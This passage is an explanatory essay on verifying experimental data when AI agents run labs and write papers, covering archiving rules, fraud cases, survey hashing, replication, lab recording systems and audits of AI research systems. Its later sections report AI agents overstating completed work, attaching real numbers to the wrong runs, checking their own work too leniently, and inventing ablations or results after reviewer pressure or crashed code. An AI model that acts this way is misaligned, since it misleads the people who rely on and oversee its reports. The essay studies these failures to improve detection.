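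The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found that agencies' plans for responding to the order generally built on existing initiatives. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), for example, relies on the existing data policy. AIP also reported concern that political appointees would enforce the order's principles. HHS has since revised its scientific integrity policy to support publishing raw data and code where feasible.

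In its 2019 code of good research practice, the German Research Foundation, Germany's main research funder, normally expects institutions to archive research data for ten years. It says research data generally means raw data. A laboratory could follow this rule without letting outsiders see the data.

| Rule | Does it cover raw instrument files? | How long? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH data policy | Where the field considers them necessary | As long as the repository or journal requires |
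| US misconduct rule | Yes, once an inquiry begins | Seven years after the case ends |
| OSTP guidance | Yes, but only as encouragement | No period |
| German Research Foundation | Generally yes | Normally ten years |
| *Molecular Brain* | Yes for blots and tissue images, otherwise the numbers analysed | No period in the 2020 announcement |

None of the American rules distinguishes a file collected by an AI agent from one collected by a graduate student. That is defensible, since both should have to meet the same standard. But it means that nobody has to record which agent, or which version of which model, was running the instrument.

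### What crystallographers have caught

X-ray crystallographers have routinely deposited data for long enough to show what the practice can achieve. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal and records the pattern of spots on a detector. Software turns the images into a list of spot intensities, and the crystallographer works out an arrangement of atoms that would produce those intensities. The Protein Data Bank, the worldwide archive of protein structures, has required the intensities for every new X-ray structure since 2008. The journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E* also collects them for small molecules.

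In early 2010 a crystallography journal announced the retraction of 70 structures by two groups at a Chinese university. The groups had taken genuine intensities from a known compound, replaced an atom or two in the model, and reported the result as a new compound, repeatedly using the same measurements. The journal found this deliberate misattribution by running checks on the deposited files.

In 2006 *Nature* published a structure of C3b, a protein of the immune system. Other crystallographers examined the deposited diffraction intensities and found no sign of the water that fills the gaps between protein molecules in a real crystal. The model also left such large spaces between molecules that it was hard to see what held the crystal together. In 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that one of its former researchers had probably fabricated this structure and about ten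 others.

Both cases support archiving, but neither depended on raw data. The intensities are calculated from the detector's images, which most crystallographers still don't have to deposit. They were enough because physics links them so tightly to the arrangement of atoms that a false model usually leaves a contradiction somewhere. Few fields have such a tight link. If somebody deposits a whole western blot, a reader can see whether anyone cropped the published version, but no equation predicts how dark each band should be.

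### Fingerprints at the first download

An archive can't show whether somebody changed a file before depositing it. Gordon, Samii and Su (2025), in *Data-NoMAD*, propose a partial solution for online surveys. A company such as Qualtrics collects the answers on its own servers, and the researcher downloads them to a laptop, where changes leave no trace. In their invented survey of 100 people, changing four answers turns a 10-point difference that could easily be chance into a statistically significant 19-point one.

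With Data-NoMAD, the researcher gives a web portal permission to fetch the answers directly from the survey company. The portal computes a SHA-256 hash for each column, stores the hashes with the survey's ID number, and passes the data on to the researcher without keeping a copy. After publication, anyone can upload the archived dataset to the portal, which recomputes the hashes and lists any columns that were removed, added or altered.

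Researchers have to delete names and internet addresses before they publish a survey, so a single hash of the whole file would flag nearly every honest dataset. Hashing each column separately avoids this problem. Suppose a table lists each person's name, favourite colour, age and preference for coffee or tea. The researcher properly deletes the names, but also changes Robert's favourite colour from green to brown. The portal will report that the name column is missing, as expected, and that someone has altered the colour column. It won't show whose answer changed or what the original answer was.

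Deleting even one respondent changes every column, however good the reason. Gordon and colleagues therefore want researchers to archive the table as they downloaded it, minus identifying details, and to make all other exclusions in a published script. Readers can then see each exclusion and disagree with it.

Some changes can happen before the download. Qualtrics labels any answers that a researcher has imported from elsewhere, and both platforms that Data-NoMAD supports can supply the original version of an edited answer. But both also let an administrator permanently delete responses without leaving a log, which Gordon and colleagues call the biggest remaining weakness. They think fixing it will require the survey companies to change their software. A confederate or a bot can also fill in the survey, and the portal will fingerprint those answers like any others. The paper describes a tool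 still in development and illustrates it with toy examples; Gordon and colleagues did not test it on published research.

Data-NoMAD is built for surveys and would be hard to adapt to an autonomous laboratory. It works because a company with no stake in the result holds the first copy of the data. In Tokyo, the laboratory itself held the first copy of the photon counts, so the agent had access to them before a portal could have fingerprinted them.

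### False files in good archives

An archive preserves false data along with true data, whether the false data come from fraud or an honest mistake. If one of Eve's bottles held the wrong compound, reanalysing the deposited spectra would still give the published answer.

Generated data are a more worrying problem, because archiving deters fraud only if fake raw data are hard to make or easy to spot. Gordon and colleagues recount how auditors exposed a 2014 paper in *Science* on changing voters' minds. The paper's first round of answers had almost exactly the same distribution as an older, unrelated survey. Later rounds lacked the clumps at 0, 50 and 100 that appear when real people rate their feelings on a scale of 0 to 100. The auditors needed the data to detect these patterns. But Gordon and colleagues point out that forgers can learn from published exposures what to avoid, and that the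 known cases have generally come to light because somebody was sloppy. The number of careful forgers is therefore unknown.

Auditors also gain little professionally from checking data and may make powerful enemies. Honest researchers whose data merely look strange can lose their reputations if they are falsely accused.

Language models have made it easier to fabricate data. Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare (2023), in *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research*, had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial comparing two eye operations, with results that favoured one of them. Two specialists who examined the dataset for *Nature* found that many patients' names didn't match their sex, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that measurements before surgery had no relation to those afterwards. A casual reader would probably have missed these problems.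 Models have improved enormously in the three years since, and it would be unwise to count on newer ones making the same mistakes.

That weakens the argument about the room lights. Realistic noise and drift are hard for a person to invent but much easier for software that has processed a lot of real data, and an agent that runs an instrument may have access to years of that instrument's files. Crystallography's checks should remain more effective because they test whether the data are consistent with physical laws as well as whether they look natural. In other fields, a reader who is still suspicious after reanalysing the files would want to examine the sample itself, but the NIH definition of scientific data excludes specimens.

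## The case for replication and physical checks

Sceptics would point out that every digital record starts after a person or a robot has loaded the sample. Whoever controls the sample can therefore control the result, and signing, annotating or archiving that result preserves it but does not make it true. On this view, only a second measurement can settle whether a finding is real, ideally one made by other people on material they prepared themselves.

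In the mid-1990s the Canadian mining company Bre-X announced an enormous gold deposit at Busang, in Indonesia, based on tests by an outside laboratory. The laboratory measured its samples correctly, but somebody had added gold to the crushed rock before it arrived. A signed and archived record of every test would only have made the fraud more convincing. The fraud was discovered in 1997, after another company, Freeport-McMoRan, drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found hardly any gold.

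Accidents can also compromise samples. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that make a biological experiment differ from its plan.

### The dispute over the signed PCR machine

Much of the argument over Heyd and Halili's signed PCR machine was about what people put into it. One Hacker News commenter liked the idea but predicted that it "will not prevent any fraud", because anyone with a little knowledge of PCR can choose samples and ingredients that give the result they want. Another complained that the project had no documented threat model, an account of who might cheat and how. A Hackaday reader raised the same objection about samples in disease screening, and concluded that safeguards have to start when somebody takes the specimen and seals it in a bag.

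Defenders replied that the machine had a narrower purpose. One Hackaday reader wrote that signing doesn't make a ruler more precise, but it stops somebody who measured four metres from reporting five. This reply is good but limited. A cheat who can't edit the file has to prepare a false sample that gives the desired answer, which takes skill and materials, and colleagues may notice. The difference in effort is larger for an AI agent, which can invent a number by writing it but needs a robot to swap a sample. But the agent could still describe the correct sample wrongly in the log without moving anything.

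Registering each sample's label in an outside log before the run would expose missing results and catch a laboratory that reran a sample until it got the result it wanted. But nothing ties the label to the liquid in the tube. Even a biological identity check has limits. Schneier on Security's *Fabricating DNA Evidence* (2009) describes researchers who showed they could construct DNA to match a database profile without any tissue from the person profiled.

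The commenter who expected no effect on fraud called replication "the gold standard in science". The maintainer of the PCR software agreed that it was valuable, but mostly because trouble repeating a result can uncover conditions that the original researchers hadn't noticed or hadn't thought important. The maintainer had seen this far more often than fraud. Someone else doubted that other scientists would usually get the same result, and linked to a 2016 *Nature* survey in which more than 70% of roughly 1,500 researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment.

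This weakens the claim that a second measurement can show whether the first one took place. If honest experiments often fail to replicate, one failure is poor evidence that the first experiment never happened. Success is not conclusive either, because a laboratory can invent a number that turns out to be right. If the experimentalist agent in Tokyo had skipped the measurement and reported something close to the predicted 39.7, another group with its own diamond could still have confirmed the law. Replication tests whether the claim is true, which is what most readers want to know, but not whether the laboratory did the work.

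A physical check on the remaining sample comes closer to doing that, and it may cost less. One Hacker News commenter asked why nobody sequenced the DNA that came out of the PCR machine to check it against what the machine had reported. This check requires no trust in the PCR machine's software, but the laboratory has to keep the tube, and somebody has to trust that it is the same tube.

### Duplicates, ring tests and witnesses

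Routine testing laboratories have long used samples to check results. In a blind duplicate, somebody outside the laboratory divides a sample in two, labels the halves so that the laboratory cannot tell they are a pair, and sends both for testing. If the laboratory invents its results or works carelessly, the two answers will probably differ. Duplicates would not have exposed the Bre-X fraud if somebody had divided the rock after the gold was added, since both halves would have contained it.

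In a ring test, several laboratories receive portions of the same material. The Hackaday reader who worried about disease screening said ring tests were normal practice in their country, and suggested that two universities could similarly study the same disease in the same people. Another reader wanted the universities to have different sponsors, so that they wouldn't share a conflict of interest.

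Proficiency testing is a ring test given as a regular examination. The American rules for medical laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) regulations, require it for many common tests. An approved provider normally sends the laboratory five samples, three times a year. To pass a round, the laboratory usually has to get at least 80% right, or 100% for blood groups. It has to treat these samples like patients' samples, and it may not send them to another laboratory or compare answers before the deadline. These prohibitions are necessary because the staff usually know which samples are from the test.

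When the answer is a quantity, organisers of these schemes often calculate a score

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organisers allow for. If the accepted concentration is 5.0 milligrams per litre and σ is 0.2, a laboratory that reports 5.5 gets a z of 2.5. By convention, anything up to 2 in either direction is satisfactory and 3 or more is a failure, so this laboratory would get a warning.

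Accreditation makes such checks part of a larger system. To accredit a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the main standard for testing and calibration laboratories, an outside body assesses its staff, methods, calibration and handling of samples. The laboratory also has to monitor the validity of its own results. The standard suggests methods such as using blind samples and retesting stored ones, and it calls for comparison with other laboratories where a suitable scheme exists. A Hackaday reader argued that an outside laboratory has no incentive to fake results, because it would lose its accreditation and might face a lawsuit. This argument is fairly persuasive for a company whose customers insist on accreditation, but most university research groups have no accreditation to lose. Accreditation also usually covers a list of specified tests, so it is hard to apply to an experiment that nobody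 has done before.

The most direct check is to have someone watch. Anti-doping programmes combine a witness with a second measurement. The athlete divides a urine sample between two bottles and seals them while an official watches. If the first bottle tests positive, the athlete can attend when the laboratory opens and analyses the second. This works because there are only two bottles and the athlete has a strong reason to attend. Witnessing would be harder in an autonomous laboratory that runs all night, because someone would have to watch the whole time.

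Keeping the AI away from the measurement altogether is easier. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which its Claude models designed small proteins meant to attach to particular target proteins. Pinching (2026) reports in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* that no human had a say in any design decision and that Anthropic sent the designs to two outside companies, Twist Bioscience and Adaptyv Bio, for testing. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that 354 of the 1,320 designs attached to their targets, and that Claude found at least one that worked for 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements. (The line above Pinching's article wrongly calls all 1,320 "binders".) The models controlled neither the samples nor the instruments, so an error in Claude's reasoning had no obvious way to affect the measurements,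 though readers still have to trust the two companies.

### When the experiment is code

Second measurements are much easier to get when the whole experiment is a computer program. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 75 papers that five AI research systems had written about problems in computing, such as scheduling transactions and moving data cheaply between clouds. Google published a plain account of the work in July, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026). The audit applies a principle the researchers call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires a recorded trail from every claim to something that supports it, such as a log line or the code that ran.

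The audit has four checks. The first reruns the submitted code and compares its score with the one in the paper. The second looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program. The third looks up every reference in scholarly databases. The fourth compares the paper's description of its method with the code. Language models decide the second and fourth by majority vote. People confirmed every problem that the first three checks flagged and a sample of the fourth's judgments.

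| System | Score matched on re-running | Broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 papers | 10 of 15 papers | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 papers |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
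| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The first column covers only 12 papers per system because one task's score depended on hardware speed. Most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking occurred because the system fit these tasks poorly, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on the second and fourth checks. The same team designed ScientistOne, Google's own system, to keep the kind of evidence the audit checks for, so its first place is unsurprising.

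Altogether, the scores matched in 42 of 60 papers, and the other 18 failed for different reasons. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the paper gave the score of a different version of the program. One paper reported 25.39 when the selected version had scored 22.79, and the auditors could trace the higher number to a side experiment in the system's own files. AutoResearchClaw's seven failures came from missing helper files, a scoring program with a different patch, and random variation between runs. None of those seven shows that the system invented a score. So even with code, which can be copied exactly, and after running each scoring program five times to measure its natural variation, the auditors had to investigate a failed repeat before they could say what it meant.

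A successful replication can also fail to expose a false claim. One of ScientistOne's papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was an ordinary routing procedure that never called a language model. The repeat still matched the reported score. Meng and Pfister give the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems did, but the paper attributes it to Google's system.

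### When the experiment is wet

Unlike copying a file, repeating a laboratory experiment uses up reagents and instrument time, and the second batch of cells or crystals is never quite the same as the first. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

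*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project in which AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that attach to a chosen protein. The researchers chose aptamers because they are unusually quick and cheap to test, but one round still takes about 10 days and costs about $3,000 for the DNA and reagents alone, or about $3 for each of roughly 1,000 candidates. A round with designed proteins takes three to six weeks. By comparison, rerunning an economist's code in trusted hardware cost less than two dollars on average.

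Cutts and colleagues tested how well 12 published computational measures could predict binding in 1,441 of their sequences. They scored each measure by how often it would rank a real binder above a non-binder, so guessing would score 0.5. Ten of the measures scored between 0.36 and 0.52. The best two reached 0.73 and 0.76, but they only estimate how well the DNA folds and don't account for the protein. These two could rule out hopeless designs, but they could hardly replace a bench experiment for confirming a disputed measurement.

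### Google's record of the bench

Since repeating everything is too expensive, a laboratory might instead keep a better record of what physically happened the first time. On 16 October 2026 Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced a system called VERID, together with the aptamer work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The software continuously updates a model of a robotic bench, including where each plate is, how much liquid is in each well and which pipette tips are left. The agent's instructions have to run successfully on a copy of that model before the robot does anything. During the run, VERID uses a single clock to timestamp everything it stores: snapshots of the model, video from above and from the side, instrument readings, and a log that links each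 line of the agent's code to the robot's commands and the matching video frames.

The video soon helped explain a faulty dilution series. An agent was trying to halve the concentration of four dyes at each step, but three of them fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the side view and saw that some pipette tips were pressing against the bottoms of the wells, so that no dye came out until the robot lifted them. Dense dye had also settled where the robot drew liquid for the next step. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the factors were between 1.92 and 1.99. According to Delley and colleagues, conventional automation logs only whether the script finished, so it would have recorded the faulty run as complete.

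Another VERID test shows a problem with relying on replication alone. VERID's model had stopped the agent from lowering eight tips into a trough, because the row of tips was 72.0 millimetres long and the trough only 71.2, so the agent stirred the dye with seven tips and left the eighth dry. Afterwards the eighth channel gave readings 28 to 47% lower than the rest and looked broken. The agent repeated the procedure with the first tip dry instead, and the low reading moved to the first channel. The dry tip had given the correct readings both times. Each of the other tips carried a film of dye on its inner wall, which added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre dose.

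A second measurement is most informative when it uses a different method from the first. Repeating the original procedure would have given seven wrong readings and one right one every time, and an outside laboratory that copied the protocol on the same kind of robot would probably have got the same results. The agent found the mistake by changing one thing and predicting where the error would then appear.

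The same group also gave an agent something close to a proficiency test. An automated system prepared four hidden mixtures, each of two food dyes, and sealed a portion of each for a separate instrument to measure. The agent had one plate, a limited supply of tips and an overhead camera, and it never saw the reference measurements. On its first set of mixtures, its score worsened from 247 to 307, on a scale where zero is perfect. A successor that inherited the first agent's notes scored 58 on a new set. Some dye pairs are much harder to tell apart than others, so part of the improvement may have come from easier mixtures. But the score is more trustworthy than the agent's own report, because it relied on sealed samples the agent couldn't touch.

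Video has limits as evidence that a run took place. It works well with food dye in clear plastic, but most laboratory liquids are colourless, and a camera can't identify what is in the bottle. Somebody also has to check the footage. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) tested whether AI models could do this from still images, using 75 cases taken before or after a laboratory step. Most models were better at confirming that a step had been completed than at judging whether the bench was ready for it. That weakness matters because a wrong tube does the least harm if somebody notices it before the robot starts. In *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs*, Alt, Picklum and colleagues log a robot's sensor data alongside the software's interpretation of the scene, which would let a reviewer find when the interpretation stopped matching the data.

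Control tests exposed a false success in the aptamer project that no camera could have caught, because the robot's movements weren't the problem. To test their designs, Cutts and colleagues mixed the DNA with magnetic beads coated in myoglobin, a protein from muscle, then pulled the beads out and sequenced whatever had stuck. Between the first and second rounds, the share of sequences at least twice as common on the beads as in the original mixture rose from 6.5% to 12.4%. But the team had also tested the DNA on bare beads and on other proteins, and 72 of the 89 binders they could compare this way attached to other targets as well. After correction for the bare beads, the success rate among new designs had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%.

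Without human help, an analysis agent worked out from the sequencing data that nearly all the indiscriminate binders folded into the same four-stranded shape, which sticks to many things. The agents used most of the third round to test other shapes, and the success rate rose to 33.5%. Without the controls, repeating the second round would presumably have shown the same false improvement, because the sticky DNA would have bound again.

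Cutts and colleagues also measured eight designs for a different protein, thrombin, separately by fluorescence. The results agreed closely with the pooled screen (correlation 0.90). The designs that the agents had adapted from known aptamers bound tightly, while the entirely new ones needed concentrations at least several times higher to bind at all well, a difference that the success rates had not shown.

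## Which failures occur: invented, misattributed or misread results

If an AI agent invents a measurement, no raw file exists for it. If the agent copies a real number from the wrong run, there is a raw file that appears to support the number. An agent can also misinterpret a good measurement, in which case every record of the experiment may be accurate. Laboratories need different records to catch each failure, so the choice of remedy depends partly on how often each one happens. Nearly all the counts so far come from research done entirely on computers, where investigators can inspect everything the agent wrote and ran.

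### Nine agents, 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 published or forthcoming papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 follow-ups. They wrote the code, ran the simulations and submitted a paper with the code and logs. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each submission four times against a checklist. Some items concerned integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper could be traced to the logs, and the agents knew these rules in advance.

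Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six agents had none. A paper failed if it missed a single item, but accepting papers that met 90% of the items would only have raised the total to 31. Awkwardly, the judge was GPT-6 Astra, the same model that wrote the most passing papers.

Some submissions failed for more than one reason. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. The judge found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only two submissions.

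The agents' record-keeping also fell short of the instructions in 128 of the 135 submissions. Each agent had to submit specific records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and a log of each training run. This suggests that asking an agent for a chain of custody may not be enough to get one.

Lee and colleagues also read the full work histories of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The program it then wrote to check that every run had finished used the launch script's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. Nobody had falsified anything, and an audit trail would have recorded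 the check as successful.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond fabrication* that "fabrication" is mostly the wrong description of these failures, at least for the numbers. They could test this because Lee and colleagues had released the agents' working files as well as the judge's verdicts.

The judge gave 540 verdicts, four for each submission. Combining the repeated verdicts left 2,376 decisions on individual integrity items, of which 469 were failures. Items comparing the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and items on whether numbers could be traced failed 38% of the time. Items meant to catch outright cheating, such as hard-coded values, failed about 1% of the time. Typical failures were a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

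Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each by hand.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting, for example) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the share from 89% to 81%. In one paper, the agent gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method when that value belonged to the baseline it was trying to beat. Another agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an error. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature and others may have been calculations that the agent never saved, so they weren't necessarily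 invented.

The labelling seems fairly reliable. Two members of the team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% after the first had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The count of traceable numbers may therefore be slightly too high.

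The study's own control test reveals a bigger problem with the four-in-five figure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took numbers from the papers and raised each by seven units in its last decimal place, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Although these values were deliberately wrong, 88% of them matched something in the agent's files. The files contain so many numbers that an invented result close to a real one would probably match one of them by chance. One supposed source for a reported 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Finding a number in the files is therefore weak evidence that the agent copied it from there.

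The fidelity of 0.9992 is more convincing because the same quantity appears in the files under a different method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few of the matches were to unrelated lines, but don't count how many of the 47 fit each pattern. Misattribution is probably the more common fault in these papers, though its exact share is uncertain. Google's audit of AI-written computing papers also found real scores attached to the wrong version of a program.

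The hand-labelled sample also left out whole numbers, so it could not include a claim of ten repeats when only nine were run. Claiming an experiment that never took place is fabrication, even if every decimal in the paper is genuine. The judge found false claims of completed work in half of the submissions. These agents may rarely invent measurements, but they quite often overstate how much work they did.

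### A checker for numbers

A useful automatic checker has to establish that a reported number belongs to the result the sentence describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a checker that only searches the agent's files for each number accepts between 87% and 95% of unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

Theirs uses no language model. It takes each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper and looks for values in the result files that round to it. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the value in the file:

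score = shared words / (√(all distinct words) × √(words in the paper's context))

Suppose a sentence has nine relevant words, a file entry has four, and they share three. There are ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32. If they shared only one word, there would be 12 distinct words and the score would fall to 0.10, below the checker's minimum of 0.12.

The checker also repeats the search with ten false values close to the reported one, and certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than all ten. This guards against false matches in files full of similar numbers with similar labels. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a file entry labelled as half-chain entropy in bits, with a score of 0.38, and the checker certified it. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring was a training setting, at 0.11, so the checker did not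 certify it.

The checker certified 85 numbers, and human annotators had judged 78 of them traceable, including 27 of the 29 in papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all results, and 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so treating an uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right.

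Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, made different mistakes. The table compares the methods on 129 results not used to tune them, 94 traceable and 35 untraceable.

| Method | Traceable results accepted | Unsupported results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 51 | 1 |

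Alfaqeeh and colleagues sensibly suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. But a certificate does not show whether the experiment was good. The method also depends on descriptive labels in the result files, so it would have very little information to use if a spectrometer exported columns called "Ch1" and "Ch2".

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers were among the 99, partly because the checker couldn't handle very large result files. Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three items per paper on whether numbers could be traced,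 so it may have examined the headline results and missed the rest. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, because they haven't labelled enough of that agent's numbers to confirm it.

### A second judge

The number of papers that pass also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the official instructions and checklist. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight models, which anyone can download.

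The Claude judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the models alone. Human experts have not settled the disagreements, and the more lenient judge may be the more accurate one.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the disagreements reflect real differences in judgment, because each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same paper. But the Claude judge graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. In a separate test by Lee and colleagues, a Claude Opus 5.5 judge graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the gap between six and 12 could therefore be noise.

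Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with the scientists who had proposed the follow-ups. The scientists read three AI-written papers for each topic, without knowing which agent had written them, and listed their criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. That is reassuring about the scientific part of the checklist, but none of the questions covered whether the reported work had taken place. The 21 passes are best read as one strict judge's opinion, not as an estimate of how often agents are honest.

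### Experiments that never happened

Fabrication occurs, and the best-documented cases suggest what triggers it. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a University of Tokyo system that takes a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the result. AI reviewers comment on the draft, and a writing agent revises it.

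When a reviewer complained about too few ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters, the writing agent often invented some. The review score then rose. The reviewers saw only the manuscript, so they couldn't detect the invention. Miyai and colleagues point out that a human would have to check the result files to discover it.

They explicitly told the agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for something it didn't have, and they gave it a structured summary of its real results that described each experiment and its outcome. The summary was particularly important, because an agent told not to fabricate still tended to do so when it had too little real information. They also used software to convert the ablation results into finished tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. This suggests that good records can prevent some false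 claims as well as expose them, which supports the case for better notebooks.

The remedies reduced the problem without ending it. Miyai and colleagues checked three finished papers against the code and results, and found that at least two described extra experiments that had never taken place. These descriptions were in the supporting analysis, where readers are less likely to look than in the main results. Of the 18 papers the system produced, some got higher review scores than the three chosen but contained more false numbers and claims. Miyai and colleagues don't say how often the agent fabricated, so their report is better evidence of how fabrication happens than of how common it is.

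Failed runs, like demanding reviewers, can lead agents to invent results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results about 80% of the time. That figure, which is still quoted, represents eight of ten tasks, all carried out by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old. An AI judge found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. When Chen and colleagues read the logs, they found that after its code crashed or software was missing, the agent often generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even though its instructions told it not to fabricate. Human reviewers caught some cases from the papers alone. One noticed a reported score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5.

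Two of 135 submissions had hard-coded results, a far lower rate than eight in ten. The tasks, judges and definitions differ too much for a proper comparison, but newer agents seem less likely to make up a whole set of results. Even within *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check four times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Any rate measured on one generation of models will go out of date quickly.

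In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025), an AI research system claimed success on eight tasks and had evidence for none of them. This system, the baseline, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts telling it to reflect on and criticize its own work. Chen's system, EviBound, used the same model but added two gates. Before a task starts, the first gate rejects any plan that doesn't specify what evidence the task will produce. Afterwards, the second looks up the run in MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments, and checks that the run finished and that the required files exist. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth.

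Chen calls all eight of the baseline's claims hallucinations, but logging to MLflow was optional for the baseline and compulsory for EviBound. A task the baseline did properly could still count as a hallucination if it wasn't logged. Chen also counts two hallucinations for a version with only the second gate, but reports that the gate blocked both claims. The results show that a system can be made to keep evidence, but they can't show how often the ungated baseline invented its results.

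The second gate also wouldn't catch most misattribution. It checks that the files exist and, if the plan asks for it, that a logged value falls within an allowed range. An agent that pointed to the wrong run could pass if that run had finished and saved the right kinds of files.

### Sound measurements, wrong conclusions

The argument since the A-Lab's 2023 paper has been about which compounds its robots made. The robots did mix and bake the powders, and the X-ray instrument did measure them, but software identified the compounds from their X-ray patterns.

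In 2024 a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave published a critique arguing that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that many of the supposedly new materials were probably known ones. The predictions had assumed that each kind of metal atom has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In many compounds, different metals share the same positions at random, and the ordered and disordered versions can give very similar X-ray patterns. Software that considers only the ordered version may therefore report a known disordered compound as a new one.

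The Berkeley researchers then issued a correction in 2026 that defined "novel" more narrowly. Yin and colleagues cite the dispute as a case where claims about novelty and yield needed correcting or were challenged after the autonomous system had finished its work. *Autonomous Research Agents*, the survey of AI scientists, concludes from the dispute that success in such a laboratory depends on identifying the product reliably.

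Deciding whether a crystal is ordered takes expertise and sometimes another measurement, so signed X-ray files would not have prevented the dispute. A better notebook could only have helped critics find the disputed step sooner.

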